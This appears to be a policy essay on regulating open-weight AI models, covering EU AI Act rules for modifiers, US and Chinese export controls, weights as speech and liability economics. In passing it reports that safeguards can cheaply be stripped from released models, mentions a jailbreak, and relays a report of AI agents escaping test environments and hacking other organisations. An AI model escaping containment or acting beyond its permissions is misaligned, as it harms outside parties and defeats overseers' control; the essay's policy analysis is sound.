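Almost no modifiers therefore have duties under this rule, as the European Commission intends. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In the guidelines, the Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking, since modifiers may use more computation in future. It also gives a practical reason for the high threshold, which is that a modification that large probably involves a lot of new data, making new documentation worthwhile.

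The numerical test is a poor guide to one of the three changes it stands for. Computation is a reasonable measure of how much someone has added to a model's abilities, but not of how much they have changed its systemic risk, because a modifier can spend $60 to remove the refusals that kept a dangerous ability out of reach. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle argue that such a modifier had changed the systemic risk significantly and become a provider. But its FAQ presents the figure as the deciding test, which suggests that the Commission doesn't plan to.

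When a developer merges several models by combining their weights, the Commission counts the computation used to train all of them towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A model merged from two that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though merging takes almost no computation. It is unclear whether a hobbyist who merged them would also cross the one-third threshold, since other people did the training.

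The original provider still seems partly responsible for small modifications. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by arguing that the provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the provider of a model with systemic risk should consider before release what happens when others remove the model's refusals, as hundreds of people did with gpt-oss. Nobody has further duties for the modified copy itself.

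Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, so the Commission doesn't treat Hugging Face as the provider of the models it stores. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium as a whole. A training run with many participants and no coordinator would be harder to fit into either description.

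### Releasers that keep out of the EU

A developer can avoid becoming a provider by explicitly excluding the European market. Suppose a laboratory supplies a model to a software company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product which it sells in France. The European Commission considers the laboratory the provider of the model, even though it never dealt with a European customer. But if the laboratory has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the software company becomes the provider instead.

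This rule gives the Commission someone to hold responsible when the releaser is out of reach, and a company that sells products in France is much easier to fine than a distant laboratory. But that company didn't train the model, so it may be unable to summarise the training data or judge the model's dangers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) raise the same concern in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* about modifiers, who can't identify and reduce risks effectively without enough information about the underlying model.

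An exclusion clause does little to keep the weights out of Europe. Someone in Lyon who ignores it and runs a copy at home places nothing on the market and so isn't a provider. The clause mainly discourages businesses from building products on the model, and businesses are the users most likely to read the terms and leave the safeguards in place.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. These models include many that people still download and modify in large numbers, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

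The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to discuss its concerns with a provider in "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers.

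The European Commission first used those powers in late August, when it sent developers binding requests for information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten firms with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the copyright group at more than 30.

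The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor their models once they are on the market. A developer that releases open weights can answer the monitoring questions only for its own API.

dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several Chinese firms were among the recipients, although the Commission hasn't named them. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these firms' answers will be an early test of whether the Act can influence the firms that matter most for open-weight AI. A firm that sells in Europe has some reason to reply, but one that only publishes files has much less to lose by not replying, and a recall order would reach only its official copy.

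The cases furthest along concern closed models. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, because their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations during the summer. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

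The EU AI Office has limited staff, so it will probably focus on the largest firms. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, fewer than a third of the office's employees work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Even if the one-third rule were much stricter, an office of this size could not examine thousands of derivative models.

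### State laws in America and a federal framework

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers directly responsible for derivatives of models they released, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan and be able to shut down the copies under their control. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

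A modifier would have become the developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The company in the example above would have fallen short of the compute threshold by a factor of about 700,000. For any smaller modification, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care over the risks from the derivative as well as from its own model. Opponents of the bill argued that this would discourage open release, since a developer can't control what strangers do with its weights. Supporters could answer that the releaser is the last party able to prevent the harm. Both points are correct, and the bill would have made releasers weigh them before publishing, at least for models of that size.

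California then adopted a narrower law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Anyone who trains a model above it must publish certain information when releasing the model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so publishing the weights triggers the duties much as launching a chatbot would. But the law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care over derivatives.

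Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to SB 53. It has the same compute threshold and revenue test, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These laws hardly cover people who modify existing models. Under SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer by using, or planning to use, enough computation to reach the threshold themselves, and no ordinary fine-tuning comes close. The revenue test means that companies releasing similar models can owe different duties. Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million, would owe the heavier duties if one of its models were large enough and the state could reach it. A young laboratory with revenue below that level could release a similar model and owe only the lighter duties, although someone who wanted to misuse the weights could get either set just as easily.

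The federal government has gone further and excluded open models. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the cyber capabilities of new models before release. The White House hasn't published the text, but according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, people familiar with the framework said it covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a risk to national security.

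The White House gave no reason for the exclusion, but Tech Brew suggests two. A safety review may seem pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. More importantly, in its view, the administration wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said in an interview that the administration was very interested in ways to build American open-source models and make them the world's preferred choice.

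The competitive motive fits what officials have said. The technical reason is weaker, because a review of cyber capabilities needn't rely on safeguards. Testers can measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a test is more valuable for an open model, because the developer of a closed model can still restrict access if testers missed something.

### Capable models below the thresholds

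In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to every law of this kind.

DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it appeared in December 2024, illustrates the problem. It uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The earlier formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, which is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's.

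Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes computation a less reliable measure of ability. The European Commission's total for the small model includes the computation used to generate training examples, even those the developer discards, unless the examples are publicly available. The total leaves out the computation that went into the larger model, so the small model may inherit abilities that took far more computation to create than was counted.

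Computation is a useful basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Defenders of thresholds don't claim that it measures danger precisely, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". A threshold can still work as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, as long as regulators can also act on models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

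This reply is convincing for closed models but less so for open ones, because the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its designation. If officials discover only after release what a small open model can do, the duties come too late for copies already distributed. Designation would have to come before publication to be useful here, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to tell the Commission before it releases a model.

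The legal standard is also relative, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months on most estimates, so the developer of an open model could argue, even above 10^25 FLOP, that the model isn't among the most advanced. But a model remains just as useful for hacking a hospital after a better one appears. The Commission can still designate a trailing model for its impact on the market, and a very popular open model might qualify.

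### Whether to place duties on modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research organisation, consider what lawmakers should do about the gap that the one-third rule leaves. They assume that developers of the original models already face regulation, and they write mainly about the EU and UK.

Their case for regulating modifiers starts from the limits of those existing rules. A modifier can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident, and either change can defeat the measures the law required of the original developer. The original developer can't predict or prevent every change. If its precautions fail, a regulator with power only over that developer can't act against whoever caused the problem. Direct duties on modifiers would fill this gap. For example, modifiers might have to test for new dangerous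 capabilities or report incidents involving their models.

However, modifiers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations around the world, so a single set of rules would suit few of them. Small businesses would bear a disproportionate burden. Much of the economic benefit of AI comes from people who adapt general models to particular fields, which the original developers lack the time and knowledge to do, and heavy duties could drive these people away. Many modifiers also know too little about the underlying model to assess it properly.

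Lawmakers could instead require original developers to guard against harmful modification, by building in safeguards or limiting the changes that others can make. Or they could leave the law as it is, clarify how existing rules on civil damages apply to modifiers, and issue voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both original developers and modifiers now, and some duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would add targeted duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

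This order makes sense for closed models. A company that offers fine-tuning through its API can inspect the customer's data, refuse a job and test the result. A developer that releases open weights loses most of these options. Modifiers of open models can easily undo what the original developer did, so in that sense the condition for regulating them is already met. Whether the resulting risk is unacceptable depends on what the model can do.

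A targeted rule would need a better trigger than computation, such as purpose. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill with a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, and the wording doesn't depend on how much training that took. A law could similarly apply to anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model with its refusals removed. It would have to allow for legitimate uses, such as forensic work after a cyberattack.

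Such a law may have to reach fewer people than the number of derivatives suggests, because a few accounts make many of the stripped copies and some of the demand is commercial. Businesses that commission, sell or host these models could be identified and held to a duty. Pseudonymous volunteers would still be hard to find, so direct duties could make stripped models less convenient to get but would probably not keep one from a determined attacker.

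### Releasing models in tiers

If the law can do little about modifiers, the decision to publish matters more. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes replacing the choice between open and closed with tiers of access. How widely a developer may share a model would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on evidence that the developer can control the risks. Developers could release low-risk models to everyone, but would restrict access or keep the weights private where misuse is a credible threat. Independent experts and AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and assess models, and governments would enforce the result.

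The proposal responds to a lack of common standards. One company can release a model with minimal testing even if another has judged an equivalent model too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta, which released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. They also argue against treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and the smaller ones don't obviously need the same scrutiny.

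Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was a voluntary step in this direction. Staged access gives defenders time to fix weaknesses the model can find, but it doesn't by itself make the final release safer.

The hardest part is deciding what should count as evidence of safety. If safeguards must survive modification, then on present knowledge no model with dangerous hacking skills could qualify. The alternative is to test how dangerous the model is without safeguards, which makes the tiers depend on capability alone. Developers can measure capability, though few have published the adversarial tests needed to do so.

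A developer may also argue that its model adds little risk because a similar one is already public. The argument is fair for any single release, since withholding the model protects nobody if people can use the similar one instead. But if regulators accept it every time, the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest, and each release makes the next, slightly stronger one easier to justify.

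That makes tiers hard to sustain in one jurisdiction. Özcan and colleagues found no international agreement on when to release weights. China's rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus on issues like content control and intellectual property. A European tier system could bind Mistral and any foreign firm that values European customers, but it could not stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights to the rest of the world.

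Within the EU, the AI Act already provides part of what a tier system would need. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which is often months before release. The AI Office also encourages providers to cooperate informally during training. But the provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish. Officials with concerns about an open model have to raise them between the notification and the upload.

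## Export licences for model weights, foreign releasers and free-speech limits

The EU can require a developer to report its largest models, but the developer can then publish them without approval. A licensing requirement would be stronger because the developer would need permission before release. Governments that have tried to license weights directly have used export law, which controls what people and companies may send abroad.

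Export law has long covered information as well as goods, so applying it to model weights requires little new law. But export officials normally decide whether a particular item may go to a particular recipient, and that process is hard to apply when a developer publishes weights to everyone at once.

### The American rule of January 2025

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists controlled items and decides which exports need a licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added entry 4E091, for AI model weights. As the law firm Faegre Drinker explains, the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure California also uses in SB 53. Training after pretraining counted towards the total.

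Anyone exporting such weights to any country needed a licence. According to National Law Review, officials would presume approval for a group of favoured countries and refusal for all others.

But the rule covered only closed models, because American export regulations don't apply to published software and technology. Models derived from open weights were also outside the rule, unless the modifier's additional training was large enough to bring them under it. A company would have needed permission to send its weights privately to one customer outside the favoured countries, but not to publish them worldwide.

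Very large open releases could also have freed some closed models from control. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that 4E091 exempted any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. If someone had released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have dropped out of the rule, even though its weights were still secret. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop rivals from getting something they lack.

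The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was rescinding the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that the department had told staff not to enforce the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the department planned a formal repeal by the end of September 2026.

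### An order that a hosted service could obey

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. According to an article in Lawfare, Washington had previously used export controls against AI chips but never against a model.

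According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

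The order was effective, but it may not have been lawful. A Harvard Law Review essay on the case, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A foreigner who uses Fable receives answers but not the weights. In 2016 the Bureau said that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

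Commerce could reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The essay draws a close parallel with software, where the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, although a determined engineer can work back from it to the original code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's reading.

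Giving a foreigner a model's weights probably releases controlled technology, so the department has clearer authority over weights than it had over access to Fable. But it largely loses that authority once a developer publishes the weights, because the exception for published software then applies.

The order worked because every request to Fable passed through Anthropic's machines. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run, regardless of borders. Z.ai must have been preparing the release for some time, so the American order is unlikely to have caused it. But the order gave foreign customers a reason to want a model that no government could switch off.

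### What penalties could take from Moonshot

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the company of breaking American export rules. He said Moonshot had accessed banned Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the allegation.

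Enforcing the 2025 rule wouldn't have helped the government here. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the rule's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest had used about a fifth of that. The rule also exempted open weights, so it wouldn't have covered K3 once Moonshot had published it.

Officials therefore considered penalties against the company, including putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which could cut it off from American chips and software. But the United States already bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms, so Moonshot would lose less than it might seem. If Kratsios is right, the company had also found a way around that ban. Listings have traditionally covered only the named companies and addresses, which leaves foreign subsidiaries free to buy. According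 to Miller & Chevalier's update, a new rule would extend listings to affiliates at least half owned by a listed company, but the Bureau had postponed it until 10 November 2026.

Treasury sanctions could do more, because they can stop Americans from paying a company or doing business with it. Moonshot's copyright licence would make such sanctions more effective. Graham and Xu explain in *Kimi's Tightrope* that K3's licence has the same $20 million clause as K3.1 Pro's, so almost every cloud platform that resells models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions prohibited those agreements, American platforms could no longer sell K3 lawfully. Graham and Xu conclude that earning revenue opens a developer to regulation.

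Sanctions are harder to use against a developer that doesn't require payment or an agreement. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so a cloud company can sell it without paying Z.ai or contacting it. Sanctions might still make cautious companies drop the model, but they would have no contract to block.

Even with K3, most other uses would continue. A company that runs the model on its own machines for its own staff needs no agreement with Moonshot and owes it nothing. People outside the United States could keep downloading the model, which is why ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a reposted commentary, argues that an American ban would do little to prevent hacking. Americans might also keep a right to download it, because the statute behind many US sanctions exempts "informational materials", though the courts may have to decide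 whether AI models qualify.

These penalties would not change K3's refusals or knowledge, even in copies downloaded after sanctions. At most, they could affect Moonshot's next model by leaving the company with less money and fewer chips. That threat should matter to Moonshot, since Graham and Xu report that it is short of computing power and expects to become a public company. Even so, it published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described US sanctions as a possibility in October, so the release is stronger evidence about the effect of threatening penalties than about the effect of imposing them.

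### Three positions on restricting open models

More than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a public letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

The arguments against restrictions apply regardless of the motives behind them. The commentary on ChinaTechNews argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while developers everywhere else kept using the models. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the publication's technology editor says a country can't stop software at its border and should strengthen its own defences. An article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time and protect some military technologies, but can no longer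 determine who leads in AI because open releases and fine-tuning communities spread innovation across many countries.

Officials who favour restrictions emphasise theft and national security. They believe Chinese developers use distillation to catch up with American companies, and that the resulting models could be dangerous in China's hands. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, also identifies a commercial aim, protecting investment in America's leading models. If customers can run a nearly equal model without paying its developer, American laboratories will find it harder to recover what they spent.

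The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Restrictions could protect American revenue fairly well, because the customers who pay most are businesses, which usually obey sanctions. Restrictions would do much less to stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy. Someone could therefore support them as trade policy while expecting little from them as safety policy.

Anthropic's position is between these two. It has often complained that Chinese laboratories distil its models. In its June statement, it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law by Congress. Anthropic was writing about its own closed models. If the same principle were applied to open weights, officials would have to decide before publication, because they could not block deployment afterwards.

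Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they apply at the right chokepoints. The decision to publish is an obvious chokepoint, but the Chinese government has the most power over that decision for the strongest open models.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their catalogue of restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. One entry covers the core technology of large models, including weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and architecture designs. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests.

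The simplest test is 10^26 FLOP of computation, which for now excludes every Chinese model that ChinaTalk considered. A model also qualifies if it has at least two trillion parameters, and this test matters more today. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above that threshold, including Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has since joined them.

The two tests give such different results because Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, as its name indicates, but only 95 billion are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train this model on

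10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 175 trillion tokens, before it reached the computation threshold. The size test covers it however long it trained. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk warns that they could build models just under two trillion to avoid the rule.

A model also qualifies if it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations for overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. Even a fairly weak model might therefore need an export licence because it ranked among the safest in the world. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree.

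Other entries in the draft come closer to regulating what a model has learned. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category, and require licences for many models trained on the less sensitive "important data". According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would also ban exports of certain AI systems that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. If this entry applied to general-purpose models with strong hacking skills, developers could not lawfully publish those models' weights abroad. Whether it would apply is unclear, because Akin considers the scope of the controlled technologies unsettled.

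The ministries treat open release leniently. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the commerce ministry, technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. A developer that wanted to open-source a restricted technology could get an "automatic licence", which the ministry says would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the developer reported them. A developer would need no licence to sell access to a restricted model through an API or an app, but would need one to install the model abroad for a customer to run. Deployment on the developer's own overseas cloud could qualify for automatic approval.

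For hosted models, the Chinese ministry counts only the transfer of the technology itself as an export, whereas the US Commerce Department in June treated a foreigner's use of Fable as one. The Chinese definition is easier to apply and doesn't require a company to know every user's nationality.

The draft's effect on open models would depend on what "automatic" means. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether these licences would be extra paperwork or a new way for the state to control open-source AI. If officials must approve every application, the licence is in effect a notification, much like the EU's. If they can delay or refuse one, the ministry could stop a release before the weights are public.

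One part of the announcement took effect on 16 October. Chinese exporters must now register exports of all the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence and is meant to tell the government what companies are exporting. They list licensing a model's weights for use abroad as an example of an export that companies must register. It is less clear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

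The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro during the consultation, which closed on 15 November. The timing fits that incentive, though the model may simply have been ready. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

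### Control by the releaser's home state

Only China's government can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes a model, because until then the weights are held by one company with offices and staff in the country. Moving abroad may not put a company beyond the government's reach. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk interprets the new registration rules as a way to bring similar deals under export control.

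Refusing a licence would also have a lasting effect, because modifiers can't remove safeguards from weights they never receive. Most duties on releasers fail because modifiers can remove the safeguards after release. But if the government grants the licence, it has no more control over later copies than anyone else. None of the three tests depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests or lacks dangerous knowledge, so a developer could satisfy the rule without changing the model.

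The larger weakness is that the home state decides according to its own interests. ChinaTalk divides the Chinese controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. The ministry's spokesperson also spoke of humanity's shared security, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But openness has brought Chinese developers users and recognition worldwide, and the ministry says it wants to encourage it. Beijing could still grant an automatic licence to a model that worries officials in London or Delhi.

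Export controls also put foreign users at risk of losing access to new models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses that build on Chinese models may face uncertainty over future releases. These businesses would have no say in whether the next version appeared.

Each state controls only its own developers. If China blocked the release of the next Kimi model, users could turn to Mistral or to an American model. For now, Chinese firms publish most of the strongest open models, so a Chinese refusal could delay the spread of a new capability by months, which is more than American sanctions are likely to achieve. To do more than delay the spread, the few countries whose developers can train such models would have to apply similar rules, but the American government has so far excluded open weights from its licensing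 entirely.

### Weights as speech

The American exemption for published software reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, as the essay in the Harvard Law Review explains. To require licences for open releases, the government would have to remove the exemption for weights, and a developer could then argue that the rule forced it to get official permission to speak.

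The closest precedents come from disputes in the 1990s over the licences the government required to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication because they gave officials too much discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision.

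In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also makes machines do things, and that the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial enough interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. So a developer who persuaded a court that weights are speech might still lose.

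Neither case settles whether weights are speech. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has argued that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute them. The strongest reason to agree is that people can't read weights the way programmers read source code. They can learn almost nothing from a file of trillions of numbers until a computer runs it. In this respect weights are more like a program's machine-readable form, and the *Bernstein* panel was careful not to say that all software is protected.

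There are also arguments for treating the release of weights as protected speech. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer may publish them partly to share a scientific result. People also use models to write and to find information, so a limit on models might indirectly limit protected speech. These arguments seem more persuasive for a university that publishes a small model with a paper about its inner workings than for a company distributing a commercial product. Whatever courts decided about weights in general, they would also be suspicious of a rule that targeted models for the political opinions in their answers.

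Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. This seems sensible even for someone who accepts Rozenshtein's view, since a court could strike down a law without safeguards years after developers had started to rely on it. A licensing law would need clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and a quick way to challenge a refusal in court, judging by what the *Bernstein* panel found missing. The June directive is a poor model because the government sent it as a confidential letter, with no warning and no detailed reasons.

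Deadlines would be the hardest of these protections to apply to weights. If officials run out of time to review a film, the usual remedy is to let people see it, and the government can still act later against a distributor who breaks the law. The same remedy would let a developer publish a model's weights, which officials couldn't then recall. But if the model has to stay private until the review ends, a slow agency can block a lawful release without ever refusing it. A licensing law would have to choose between these risks, though it could reduce both by starting the review during training, before the developer is ready to publish.

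## The economics of making the releaser pay for harm done by others

Liability works by making developers expect to pay for harm, so officials don't have to decide anything before a developer publishes. The economic case for making releasers liable is that the people who misuse open models are often judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay damages. The main objection is that releasers might stop publishing if they were liable.

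### When the damages exceed what a person owns

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 in damages like one with $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

Suppose that taking care costs x and reduces the probability of an accident to p(x), and that an accident does harm h. Society does best when people choose the x that minimises x + p(x)h. But someone who is indifferent to risk and whose assets, y, are smaller than h will minimise x + p(x)y. The less they own, the less care they take, and below some level of wealth they take none. They also engage in the risky activity too often, because they bear only part of its cost. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing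 billions in losses.

The liability rule also affects how much care people take. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that people with few assets take more care under negligence, because proper care frees them from liability, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite where care costs money and not just effort.

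Some people who cause harm can pay for it but are hard to find. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that economists should separate this problem from insolvency. The distinction is useful for open models because the two problems have different remedies. The threat of prison may deter someone who modifies a model and has no money, but not someone who expects to remain anonymous.

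Lawmakers could instead require people to carry insurance or own a minimum amount of assets before they do something risky. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may also exclude people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Anonymous modifiers would probably ignore the rules.

Another remedy in the 1986 paper is to extend liability to a party connected with the person who does the harm. This reduces risk to the extent that the connected party has assets at stake and can control what that person does. Releasers often have the assets, but they lose almost all control once they publish the weights.

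### When the maker should cover the shortfall

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when the maker of a dangerous product should pay for what its customers do to other people. Guns are their main example. In their model, many manufacturers compete, and both the manufacturer and the customer can reduce the risk of an accident.

If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, only they need to be liable. They will buy the product only when it is worth the risk, and they will use it carefully. They will also pay extra for safety features that reduce their expected damages, so manufacturers will supply those features even without being liable.

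Customers who can't pay in full for the harm they cause won't pay extra for a sufficiently safe product. Hay and Spier show that the best strict liability rule in this case makes the customer pay as much as possible and the manufacturer cover the rest. Customers still take too little care, but manufacturers have the right incentive to make the product safe. The product's price also rises to include the expected damages, so people buy less of it. Hay and Spier say similar results hold for customers who have money but are unlikely to be held responsible. This group would include many anonymous modifiers.

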